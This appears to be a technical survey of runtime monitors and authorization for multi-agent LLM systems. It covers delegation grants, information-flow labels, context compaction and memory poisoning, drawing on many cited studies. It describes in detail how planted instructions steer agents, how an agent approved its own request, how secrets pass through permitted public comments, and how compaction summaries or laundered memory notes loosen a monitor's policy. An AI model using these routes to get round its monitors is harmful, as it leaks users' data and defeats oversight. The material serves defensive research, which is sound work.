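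Some of the researchers behind the replay later tested a live model in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026). They simulated a medical evacuation service whose agent may share casualty records only with permitted facilities. When the agent used a small language model and was exposed to a planted instruction, it broke the rules in 6 of 12 runs without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. Zero failures in 12 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 24%. The monitor also blocked an average of 4.6 calls per run when there was no planted instruction.

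In a larger test, a fixed program that did not have the rules built in replaced the model. It broke them in 77% of 400 missions without the monitor and in none with it. The share of missions that delivered the record fell from 100% to 85%, because in some missions the program could reach no permitted facility. This loss is much smaller than in the τ-bench study, but the program was written to read the reason for each refusal and try a suitable alternative, and a language model may respond less sensibly.

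Kekatos and colleagues then looked for ways around their own monitor and found that the agent could create, copy or summarise a record in a forbidden place. The location rule was correct, but mediation was incomplete because the monitor did not apply the rule to those three tools.

They also found that the agent could approve its own request. The rule required an approval before the record was released, and one of the agent's tools could issue that approval. The agent used the tool and then released the record. The monitor's log correctly recorded that an approval came before the release, but not who gave it. Kekatos and colleagues now record who issues each approval and reject any that come from the agent itself. This may not be enough in a workflow with several agents, because an orchestrator that has followed a planted instruction could approve its delegate's request.

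## Delegated actions and the authority behind them

When an orchestrator reads a planted instruction and then approves its delegate's request, it uses the user's authority for the attacker's purpose. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) based the idea on an incident at Tymshare, which rented out computer time.

Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the company's billing file. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one chose the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the bills.

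Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking file names would not have solved this, he argues, because some users had good reasons to send output to that directory, and it contained other sensitive files that the compiler's programmers could not have listed in advance. His solution is the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a thing and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no authority over the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

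Capabilities work less well for agents. The compiler's code determines which capability it uses for each output, but a language model makes that choice after reading text that an attacker may have written. If an agent is allowed to read a mailbox and post on a public page, an attacker can persuade it to post the mail. Capabilities limit the authority that a confused agent can misuse, but they don't stop the agent from being confused.

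### Three failures in the contract workflow

Tran-Truong and colleagues describe three things that can go wrong in the contract workflow. The simplest is the leak discussed earlier, in which the formatting delegate sends the covenants to the attacker's address.

The delegate might also create a delegate of its own and give it tools that the first delegate does not have. The new agent then has authority that the user never granted, even though nothing has leaked yet.

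Finally, the user might cancel the task while the delegate still has a working token. A delegate waiting in a queue could then act on permission the user has withdrawn. A delegate could also mistakenly widen authority or act after a cancellation, even without any planted text.

### Grants that can only shrink

DelegateGuard, the monitor that Tran-Truong and colleagues built, keeps a table of capabilities outside the models. Each capability refers to a grant with seven parts:

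G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

| Part | Meaning | Value for the formatting delegate |
|---|---|---|
| h | The holder | The formatting delegate |
| p | The purpose | contract.summarize/format |
| L | Labels of the data it may carry | contract.confidential |
| O | Operations it may perform | Transform, transmit |
| S | Sinks it may send data to | The response to the user |
| d | Levels of further delegation allowed | Fewer than the orchestrator has |
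| r | Whether someone has revoked the grant | No |

The labels come from the software that fetches the data, so the model does not choose them.

When an agent proposes an action, the monitor allows it only if all of the following are true:

- The agent is the holder of the capability.
- The action's purpose equals p or is a sub-purpose of it, as a folder path can lie inside another.
- The operation is in O, the sink is in S, and every label on the data is in L.
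- Nobody has revoked the capability or any capability from which it descends.

A request to post the covenants to an outside address fails because S contains only the response to the user.

Delegation has a similar check. The monitor creates a child grant only if the parent is active, has some delegation depth left, and satisfies:

p_child ≼ p_parent, L_child ⊆ L_parent, O_child ⊆ O_parent, S_child ⊆ S_parent, d_child < d_parent

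Here ≼ means "equals or is a sub-purpose of". This rule, called attenuation, allows authority to be narrowed but never widened when it is passed on. If the orchestrator requests a formatting delegate that can reach the outside address, but its own grant lacks that address, the monitor refuses the request before the delegate reads anything. The depth falls at each step, so every chain of delegation must end. Revoking a capability revokes every capability below it.

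The guarantee follows by induction on the number of handoffs. The user's original grant obviously lies within itself. Suppose that every grant made after n handoffs lies within the original. A grant made at the next handoff lies within its parent, so it also lies within the original. For sinks, this gives a chain:

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ … ⊇ S_k

The last agent in the chain may use a sink only if that sink is in S_k, and every sink in S_k was already in S₀. The same holds for purposes, labels and operations. The monitor therefore never allows an action that exceeds what the user originally granted, no matter how many agents are involved or what they write to one another.

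The proof needs the same four conditions as before. Here, complete mediation has to cover tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and requests for new delegates. The trace is trustworthy only if its labels are also correct.

Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee is only as precise as the grant. The monitor checks labels and sinks separately, so if one grant covers confidential contracts and press releases, and allows sending to the user's inbox and a public page, it also allows sending a confidential contract to the public page. To exclude that combination, an operator has to issue two grants.

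### What the tests establish

Tran-Truong and colleagues first tested the monitor on 45 attacked cases, covering five office workflows, three places to plant text and the three failures described above. They paired each attack with a legitimate action. The monitor blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. They warn that this test only checks conformance, because each attack attempted something outside the grant and any correct implementation would have blocked it. Their test on 517,401 emails from the Enron archive also provides little evidence of security, though it shows that the software can handle that many messages.

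A more realistic test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its agents exchanged free-form messages, received an explanation when the monitor blocked an action, and could revise their plan once. The monitor reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 of 45 (84%) to 9 (20%), and all 45 runs without an attack still finished their task with it on. In one run, the model retried a forbidden transmission and the monitor blocked it again.

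The main tests used only small models with three and seven billion parameters, so the 84% may not apply to stronger models. A supporting test of the monitor used four models, two of them with 70 billion parameters or more, and between 11% and 20% of runs leaked.

The researchers also wrote 26 attacks of six kinds. In two kinds, an agent requested authority outside the grant. In the other four, it stayed within the grant and invented a suitable purpose, left the labels off a secret, wrote something to shared memory for a second agent to forward, or put a secret in a permitted public comment.

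| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate tasks blocked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Fixed list of permitted sinks | 3 | 0 |
| Rules on which labels may reach which sinks | 3 | 0 |
| Output monitor that looks for the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

By this measure, DelegateGuard did no better than a fixed list, which is far simpler. It did do better in ten further cases, blocking all ten actions where the fixed list allowed them. In five of these cases, a delegate acted after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five, a delegate sent the wrong data to a permitted sink.

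This test also let the attacking agent declare its own labels, which DelegateGuard's design forbids. That made the test harsher than the design assumes, but correct labels would not have prevented every leak.

### A secret in a permitted public comment

All three leaks in the 26 attacks, and all nine in the runs with Qwen2.5-7B, happened in the code review workflow. Its agent reads about a security flaw that is still confidential and posts a review comment that outsiders can see. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor which ignores the content and length of messages cannot prevent such leaks. They call this result Proposition 1, and the proof is short:

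1. Take a harmless comment that the monitor allows. Its decision depends on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants.
2. Replace the text of the comment with a secret, and leave everything else the same.
3. The monitor doesn't read the text or measure its length, so it makes the same decision and allows the comment.
4. Outsiders can see the comment, so the attacker reads the secret.

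The second step assumes that the secret can be sent under the same labels as the harmless comment. That is true if the grant allows the secret's label at this sink, or if the agent can drop the label. If the labels were always correct and the grant excluded the secret's label, the monitor would refuse the comment. The claim that "arbitrary secret content" can get through is therefore too broad for a system with reliable labels. The proposition still applies to code review, because even a legitimate comment about a confidential flaw carries the flaw's label.

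The same pattern appeared in three other workflows with publicly visible sinks, where 36 of 84 attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when every permitted sink was treated as internal.

They recommend adding a content check at public sinks, which could be an output monitor or declassification (a trusted decision to release a particular text). Their output monitor blocked every message containing a marker planted in the secret, including legitimate messages that carried confidential content to the user or to an internal note. In full workflow runs, it let only 20% of the harmless tasks finish. Using it only at public sinks should avoid most of these false blocks, because only code review has such a sink, but they leave building the combination to future work.

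A content check would also give a weaker guarantee, because text matching misses a reworded secret and a judge only estimates whether a comment reveals one. A person could approve each public comment, but this takes time and works only if they notice the problem.

For some tasks, an operator can avoid judging content by limiting what the agent may write. If the agent must choose one of eight prepared status messages, each message can reveal at most three bits through its wording. This would suit an agent that reports whether a build succeeded, but not one that writes code reviews.

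### One extra sink

The guarantee limits every agent to the user's original grant, so a mistake in that grant affects the whole workflow. In DelegateGuard, trusted software called the adapter creates the first grant from the user's request, and deriving it correctly is a separate engineering problem.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the same monitor with grants that contained different mistakes. When the grant allowed only what the task needed, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. When it also included an outside address, added for convenience, 30 attacks succeeded, and the monitor blocked only the 15 that acted after a cancellation. Attenuation offered no protection because the orchestrator held the extra address and could legitimately pass it on.

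Other mistakes blocked legitimate actions instead. When the grant omitted permission to transmit, for example, the monitor blocked all 45 of them. Users would notice this immediately, but an extra address causes no visible problem until somebody uses it for an attack, so it could remain in a grant for months. The researchers therefore want a user or an organisational rule to confirm every new outside sink.

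### Stopping work that is already under way

Marking a capability as revoked stops the monitor from approving further actions, but may not stop an action it has already approved. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested for this gap in popular agent frameworks, using small scripted workflows with no language model. In LangGraph, LlamaIndex, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI, a tool running on a separate thread could still complete its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

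Approval steps had a similar problem, because an action on a parallel branch could go ahead while the workflow was paused for approval. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, and all 577 actions that shared a step with an approval request took effect before anyone could answer it, so a rejection came too late to prevent them.

The problem is harder when the work has moved to another service. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with a provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the local process exit. A remote worker can still take the message from the queue and turn the reservation into a purchase, because the queue accepted the message while the token was valid.

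Zhu and Wang require a fence at every service that can produce a lasting effect. After a cancellation, the fence rejects anything that depends on the withdrawn authority. The system also has to account for every message in transit between services. If a service cannot confirm its state, the system reports the result as indeterminate instead of assuming success. In their small simulated test, a scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only stopped issuing new authority. Adding fences blocked the action in two other runs.

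Complete mediation therefore has to apply when an action takes effect as well as when an agent requests it. For example, *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) checks each registered device command again just before it runs, using the same software lock as incoming cancellations, so a command has either started before the cancellation arrives or fails the check. At each handoff, the runtime also limits the delegate to what both its parent's authority and the administrator's policy for that delegate allow. The design does not account for attackers who adapt to evade it. More generally, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after a handoff or delay, and passing a shutdown on to any delegates still running.

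Cancelling everything below an agent can also stop too much. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both delegate work to the same records agent. If the user withdraws the scheduling agent's delegation, the records agent should still be able to work for billing. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat delegations as arrows in a graph G that starts from the user. If any one path from the user is enough to authorise an agent, withdrawing arrow e should stop exactly these agents:

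T(e) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents reachable from the user. The formula selects the agents that lose their last path from the user. Shared agents occurred in 13 of the 25 LangGraph workflows that Liu and colleagues built. In each of 320 tested withdrawals where a shared agent had another path, the formula kept the agent running, while a rule that revoked the whole subtree stopped it.

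When a user withdraws several delegations at once, the system must calculate their effect together. Suppose the user withdraws both delegations to the records agent. Neither withdrawal alone would disconnect the agent, because the other delegation would still authorize it. A system that computes the two results separately and then combines them would therefore leave the agent running with no authority behind it.

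DelegateGuard avoids part of this problem because it revokes capabilities rather than agents. The records agent would hold one capability from each parent and lose only one. But if the other capability is broad enough, the agent might use it to continue the cancelled work. This is similar to the case of Hardy's compiler, which also had authority from two sources. Zhu and Wang would let shared work continue only after the system records a switch to a valid source of authority that doesn't depend on the cancelled one.

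### What common frameworks enforce by default

Popular frameworks provide few of these protections by default. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. It listed eight requirements, including narrower authority at each handoff, quick revocation and decisions made outside the model. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of them by default, and MCP partly met some.

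Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose, so they have an interest in finding gaps. Their evidence is strongest for LangGraph, where they ran a scripted agent and watched its unauthorised tool calls execute. They only inspected the code for CrewAI and AutoGen, and only read the specification for MCP. They acknowledge that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorisation system.

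An independent audit supports part of their conclusion. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to payment services. The "capability" in the title means a tool that an agent can see, rather than an unforgeable token. All of these systems let developers choose which tools to expose, but none checked by default, before running a call, whether the user or operator had authorised the particular values in it.

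For example, an agent may need a tool that updates the bank account for a merchant's payouts. The framework checks that the tool exists and, in common cases, that the account number has the right format, but an attacker's account number has that format too. In a test with a simulated payment service, LangChain's default code changed the payout account to the attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic's own monitor, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the account was not on the operator's list of allowed accounts.

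An attacking model then received ScopeGate's reasons for each refusal and revised its attempts over 40 rounds. ScopeGate blocked all 29 of its unauthorised calls. The test was small, but one would expect this result from a fixed list that the attacker cannot change. An early version of ScopeGate had a bug that let the special value "not a number" pass the spending limit, because checking whether that value exceeds the limit returns false. The corrected version requires a finite number within the permitted range.

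Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. A server that uses it must reject any token issued for a different server, so a token stolen from one server won't work at another. The specification has no rule for narrowing authority when one agent delegates to another. When an agent's software needs another permission, it requests a new token covering that permission and those it requested before, so the agent's authority can grow during a long session, though only if the authorisation server grants the request. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 public MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication.

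Zhan and colleagues compared what the same systems do when someone cancels a task:

| System | Default limit on a delegate's authority | What happens on cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | None | The run stops, but a tool call may already have started |
| CrewAI | None | There is no cancel command, only limits on time and repetitions |
| AutoGen | None | Tools that can be interrupted stop, and others finish |
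| MCP | A token works at only one server, if the server uses authorisation | The receiver may ignore the request |

Developers can add approval steps and checks to all three frameworks. AutoGen now receives only maintenance, but its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, also let a tool finish after a cancellation in Khan's tests.

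## Shared context: memory, summaries and the origin of text

DelegateGuard can control where a contract goes only while the contract carries the right label. The software that fetches the contract can attach that label reliably. Keeping it attached is harder, because agents usually read a document, combine it with other material and write something new.

Shared context is the text that several steps or several agents draw on. It includes the conversation so far, the scratchpad where an agent keeps working notes, the memory that lasts beyond a session, and the summaries that replace any of these when they grow too long. Once a model has rewritten such text, nothing in the result shows where each part came from. Suppose the orchestrator's notes contain two lines, "extract the covenants" and "post them to the archive address". The first comes from the user's task and the second from the planted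 clause, but the same model wrote both in the same style.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control keeps the record of origin outside the text. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a version for agents called FIDES. Each piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. When an agent combines data x and y into z, the labels combine as well:

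- z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted.
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

Nobody can tell precisely which parts of a prompt affected a model's output, so FIDES gives the output the labels of everything in the prompt. Ordinary code checks these labels before a tool call. One rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it was based entirely on trusted data. Another allows data to be sent only to people on the data's list of permitted readers.

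In the contract workflow, the contract is labelled as untrusted and perhaps as readable only by the user and a lawyer. Once the orchestrator has read the contract, its notes, summary and messages to the delegate carry the same labels. The monitor then blocks any of this text from being sent to the attacker's address. Rewording the planted clause doesn't help the attacker, because the monitor checks only the labels.

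This guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers the data an agent sends. It does not cover what an outsider might infer from the agent's choice of tools, since full secrecy is not a property of single runs. Costa and colleagues decided against a stronger rule because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

### When everything becomes untrusted

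Even the weaker guarantee is expensive. Costa and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent running on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

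Once an ordinary agent restricted by labels and checks reads one stranger's email, it can take no consequential action for the rest of the conversation. Travel tasks were an exception because the rules let many travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted text. Researchers call the general problem label creep. *APPA* (2026) proves that a run's label can only tighten as the agent reads more, unless somebody relabels the data.

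Labels also spread from agent to agent. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without a language model, using tasks of 20 tool calls spread over five agents. They measured the share of calls that introduced a high-sensitivity label or ran under one. An orchestrator that relays results between agents picks up every sensitive label in those results and adds it to later messages. With four sensitive calls per task, this raised the share by about five percentage points compared with direct exchange.

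Gregory and colleagues found that direct links, more agents and grouping the sensitive tools in a few agents all reduced the loss. But connecting every pair of agents directly creates 10 links to monitor with five agents and 190 with 20. No arrangement eliminated the loss, so they conclude that such systems also need declassification.

### Keeping the plan apart from the text

FIDES completes more tasks than the labelled ordinary agent in three of the four settings because it hides untrusted text from the planning model (the planner). When a tool returns such text, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For example, if the user wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague, the planner passes the variable containing the emails to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The quarantined model writes the summary into another variable, and the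 planner sends the summary to the colleague without reading it.

The summary keeps the labels of the emails. *SPA* (2026), which applies similar labels to agents that persist across several requests, notes that a quarantined model therefore cannot turn an attacker's text into trusted text. But an email can still make the quarantined model write an empty or misleading summary.

Sometimes the planner has to learn something from the text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and a policy may accept this one bit even though it comes from an untrusted source. An attacker may be able to change the answer but cannot fit a new instruction into it.

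In Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo test, no attacks succeeded with the checks on, after they discounted three cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES and 152 against the ordinary agent, so hiding text helps, but the guarantee comes from the checks.

CaMeL separates the plan from the text more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in restricted Python, so planted text cannot add a step to it. An interpreter runs the program, and a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text, which can still corrupt those values. Each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, which a policy checks at every tool call.

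Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out a drawback of CaMeL, that its plan cannot depend on what the tools return. A request to carry out the tasks on a to-do list needs a plan that depends on the list's contents. FIDES lets the planner open a variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's labels.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of other agents, but in Ma and colleagues' tests it completed less than half as many tasks as an undefended agent. The choice of model may explain part of the difference. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and designs such as CaMeL and FIDES require a model to handle variables correctly. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with the reasoning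 model o1.

Kolluri and colleagues also let the user endorse a piece of text, which relabels it as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. Their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES on AgentDojo. However, if an attacker has planted an eleventh task and the user endorses the email without noticing it, that task becomes trusted too.

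### Estimating which text mattered

A system could also keep only the labels of inputs that actually influenced the output. *Sightline* (2026) estimates this influence. In tests with an agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and had misses in 3.9% of episodes. No attack got past the integrity rule in these tests, but an adaptive adversary can look for wording that makes the estimate wrong. Keeping every label blocks useful work, but dropping labels based on an estimate will let some leaks through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also treats it as an open question which parts of a model's context should carry separate labels.

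*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang et al., 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that traces influence after a run has finished. NeuroTaint searches the log for source text that reappears, copied or reworded, in a sensitive call. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call had the source contained something neutral. This can reveal a poisoned search result that redirected an agent to an attacker's website without any of its text appearing in the call. NeuroTaint also stores labels with memories, so it can connect a report to a document the agent read days earlier.

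Cai and colleagues compared it with FIDES on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive call:

| System | Flows found (of 200) | False alarms (of 200) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |

The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of flows found. The 106 false alarms are a fair example of the errors a system makes when it judges by the route from one tool to another and ignores the content. The 92 misses are less informative because the tested version of FIDES relied on known routes between tools. The original design labels everything a model writes after reading a source, so it should not miss a flow within one session. The tested version raised no alarms on four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the misses.

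NeuroTaint blocks nothing, so it can help investigators find out how a contract leaked but cannot prevent the leak. Running it before each call would not produce a guarantee either, because it relies on similarity scores and a model's judgement.

### A summary in the user's place

Some monitors, including Progent, avoid tracking data by deriving permissions from the user's request. Progent's policy lists the permitted calls and limits their arguments. A language model writes this policy before the agent reads any documents, so planted text cannot influence the initial version. Progent reads the request from a fixed place in the conversation, where the user's latest message should be.

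Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that context compaction can put a model-written summary where such a monitor reads the request. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded (100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex), the harness inserted the summary as a user message. The code of eight other harnesses does the same.

In their example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. One transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker. The agent tries to obey, but Progent blocks the transfer because a question about spending requires no payment. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent derives a new policy from the summary, and that policy permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker.

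Progent normally writes its initial policy once per session. Fei and colleagues had it write a policy for each request instead, because an agent with a frozen policy completed the second of two tasks in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 after the change. The failure therefore affects systems that update their policies as a user's requests change, which long sessions require.

The effect of a summary depends on its position. Summaries in the user's place led to broader permissions in 21 of 30 cases, and 16 of those policies named the attacker's account. When Fei and colleagues supplied the same summaries as tool results, none of 28 policies changed. Removing account numbers from the summary is not enough. Of 410 banking policies derived from summaries without the attacker's account, 78 still allowed the transfer, usually because they did not restrict the recipient.

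More recent models write safer summaries when the planted text is an instruction. Two of them flagged it as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. They rarely flagged an account number that the attacker presented as ordinary data. To test this case, Fei and colleagues had the user state the landlord's account and ask about a notice, which the attacker had forged to include a different account. After compaction, the user asked to pay this month's rent. The table shows how often the new policy allowed a payment to the attacker:

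| Source of the policy | GPT-4o writes the policy | GPT-5.5 writes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | 290 of 320 (91%) | 189 of 320 (59%) |
| The user's own words | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

These figures count permissions rather than payments. When an agent acted on policies derived from the summaries, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

The monitor lacked a trustworthy trace because the harness had recorded text from a model as the user's. Progent's enforcement code worked correctly throughout, and nobody tampered with it.

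### How much the text alone can reveal

Fei and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every monitor whose only evidence of authorship is the text itself, so a better summary or a more capable policy writer would not solve the problem. Let t be all the text the monitor reads, including one record such as the rent notice. Let G(t) be the probability of that text when the record is genuine, and F(t) its probability when the attacker forged the record. Let a(t) be the probability that the monitor, having read t, allows a payment to the account in the record.

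The rate of admitting genuine records is the sum of G(t)·a(t) over all texts, and the rate for forged records is the sum of F(t)·a(t). The difference is:

admit(genuine) − admit(forged) = Σₜ a(t) · [G(t) − F(t)]

The monitor reads only t, so the same a(t) applies whoever wrote the record. Because a(t) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when a(t) is 1 for every text with G(t) > F(t) and 0 for all others. This gives the bound:

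admit(genuine) − admit(forged) ≤ Σ [G(t) − F(t)], summed over texts where G(t) > F(t)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A monitor can reach the bound by admitting exactly those texts that are more likely to be genuine, but it would need both distributions to identify them.

If the attacker imitates the landlord's notices perfectly, the distance is 0, and a monitor that admits 95% of genuine notices also admits 95% of forged ones.

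Now suppose that 95% of genuine notices and 75% of forged ones contain a plausible reference number, and that they are otherwise indistinguishable. The distance is 0.2. A monitor that admits only notices with such a number accepts genuine and forged notices at these rates, which exactly meets the bound. An attacker with three independent attempts would have a 98% chance of getting at least one forgery accepted. At the same distance, a monitor that refused every forgery could admit at most 20% of genuine notices. The attacker can also reduce the distance by imitating genuine notices more closely.

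The bound explains why the models flagged planted instructions. Genuine rent notices don't normally tell an agent what to do, so notices with planted instructions differ greatly from them, whereas a forged account number looks like any other account number.

### Carrying over the user's own words

Fei and colleagues' repair gives the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent continues from the summary, while the policy writer receives only what the user wrote. This works in three steps:

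1. When a user message arrives, the harness uses a secret key to compute a tag from the session, the message's number and its exact text. The agent cannot access the key.
2. At compaction, trusted code copies all the user's messages verbatim and computes another tag for the complete list in order.
3. Before the policy writer runs, a gate checks all the tags, the order, and whether the number of messages matches the harness's own count. If any check fails, the new policy permits nothing.

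All three checks are necessary. Without a tag on each message, an attacker could insert forged messages. Without a check on the order, an attacker could replay an old request to pay. Without the count, an attacker could leave out the user's later message cancelling the payment.

Fei and colleagues prove that the policy writer receives exactly the user's messages or nothing, provided that nobody can forge a tag, the harness attributes messages correctly, and the attacker cannot reach the keys and counters. Under these conditions, an attacker may be able to stop the agent from working but cannot shape its permissions.

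They reran 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes. Without the gate, and with the summary given as a user message, seven attacks succeeded and the agent completed nine tasks. With the gate, no attack succeeded while the agent read the summary. The agent then completed 13 tasks when the summary was a user message and 19 when it was a tool result, compared with 27 in the original runs before compaction. Zero successes in 40 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%, so the proof is stronger evidence than the reruns.

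They also tried eight adaptive attacks on the gate, including replaying, reordering and omitting messages. In all 608 trials, the policy writer received either the user's complete messages or nothing. A simpler filter, modelled on one that OpenAI added to Codex, excludes messages marked as summaries. It supplied the same text as the gate within a single process, but accepted replayed and spliced messages from files the agent could edit.

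The gate cannot supply details that the user leaves out. In five or six of the 40 episodes, depending on how the agent received the summary, the policy would still have allowed the attacker's action because the user's request did not specify the recipient. If the user says "pay the account in the landlord's notice", the authenticated words contain no account number, so the monitor has to take it from the notice and the bound applies again. The monitor then needs either evidence of where the notice came from, such as a signature, or an account number from a trusted lookup.

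In Claude Code, the parent agent writes the first message a delegate receives, and the harness presents it as a user message. In the contract workflow, a policy derived from that message would therefore depend on what the orchestrator wrote after reading the planted clause. The harness could instead give the delegate's policy writer the user's authenticated messages, but Fei and colleagues have not yet tested their gate with several agents.

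### Memory that outlasts the session

In a memory poisoning attack, an attacker gets an agent to store text that causes harm in a later session. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of a web page with an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. An agent reads the page while doing research and saves a note in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent retrieves the note and sends the list.

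The origin of an attacker's text can become hidden in three ways. The agent may rewrite the text as its own note, a trusted tool may repeat it, or the attacker may plant it in several places so that the copies seem to confirm one another. When the agent stores any item, Louck's monitor records the item's origin based on the channel it came through. Anything derived from untrusted material remains untrusted, as in FIDES. The monitor allows a consequential action based on an untrusted item only if two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant value or the user approves that exact action with a single-use token.

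In tests with eight models, the three kinds of laundering succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and never with this monitor. The monitor also allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. Other types of defence let through 47% to 68% of the laundering attacks, but Louck wrote the versions tested himself. The one based on FIDES and CaMeL did no better than no defence because it treats all stored memory as clean. Storing the labels with each memory would presumably improve it.

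Allowing confirmation by trusted sources limits how much label creep reduces task completion. When Louck removed this option in a related test, completion fell from 96% to 77%. However, the protection depends on the sources being independent. When an attacker compromised two sources that shared an upstream supplier, a monitor that only counted confirmations failed in 67% of cases. Louck's monitor counts such sources as one and blocked all of these attacks, but when the two compromised sources were independent, it also failed in 67% of cases.

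A model checker verified the design for a small system with three memory slots and at most two sessions. Louck extends the argument to larger systems partly by hand. The proof assumes that the monitor assigns each item's origin correctly, so it too depends on a trustworthy trace. The proof covers the system's actions but not its answers, so a poisoned memory can still mislead a user who asks for advice.

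Louck's monitor and Fei and colleagues' gate solve different parts of the problem. A record of origin prevents a stranger's note from gaining authority, but it doesn't stop an attacker from replaying a user's message from last week, because that message's origin is genuine. To catch the replay, the monitor also has to check whether the message belongs to the current list of requests and whether the user has since cancelled it. Louck requires a fresh token for each action that depends on unconfirmed memory, while Fei and colleagues check the whole sequence of messages.

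Louck's guarantee covers one agent's memory and excludes memory that several agents share. If the orchestrator saves a note about the contract and a delegate reads it later, the delegate's monitor needs both the note and a record of where it came from, and there must be a reason to trust whoever supplied that record.

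## Workflows that cross from one agent or organisation to another

A two-state automaton can enforce the rule "No Send after FileRead" when a single agent does all the work. If two agents share the work and each has its own monitor, a contract can leak even though both monitors apply the rule correctly. Suppose agent A opens the contract and passes the text to agent B, which emails it to a stranger. A's monitor moves to its "file read" state, but A never sends an email. B's monitor is still in its starting state when B sends the email, because B has not opened any file.

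"Send" here means sending something out of the workflow. If it also covered messages between agents, A's monitor would prevent the leak, but A could never delegate anything after reading a file.

### One rule, two monitors

Adding monitors helps when they all observe the same system, because any of them can halt a run that breaks its rule. Here, each monitor observes a different part of the run. One checks that A does not send after A has read a file, and the other checks the same for B. Neither can check that B does not send after A has read a file, because neither receives both events.

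A single monitor can judge the split rule from one run if it observes all the relevant events, whereas it could detect the calendar leak only by comparing two runs. Pandey and colleagues classify such failures by whether the rule requires comparing runs and by how much the monitor can observe.

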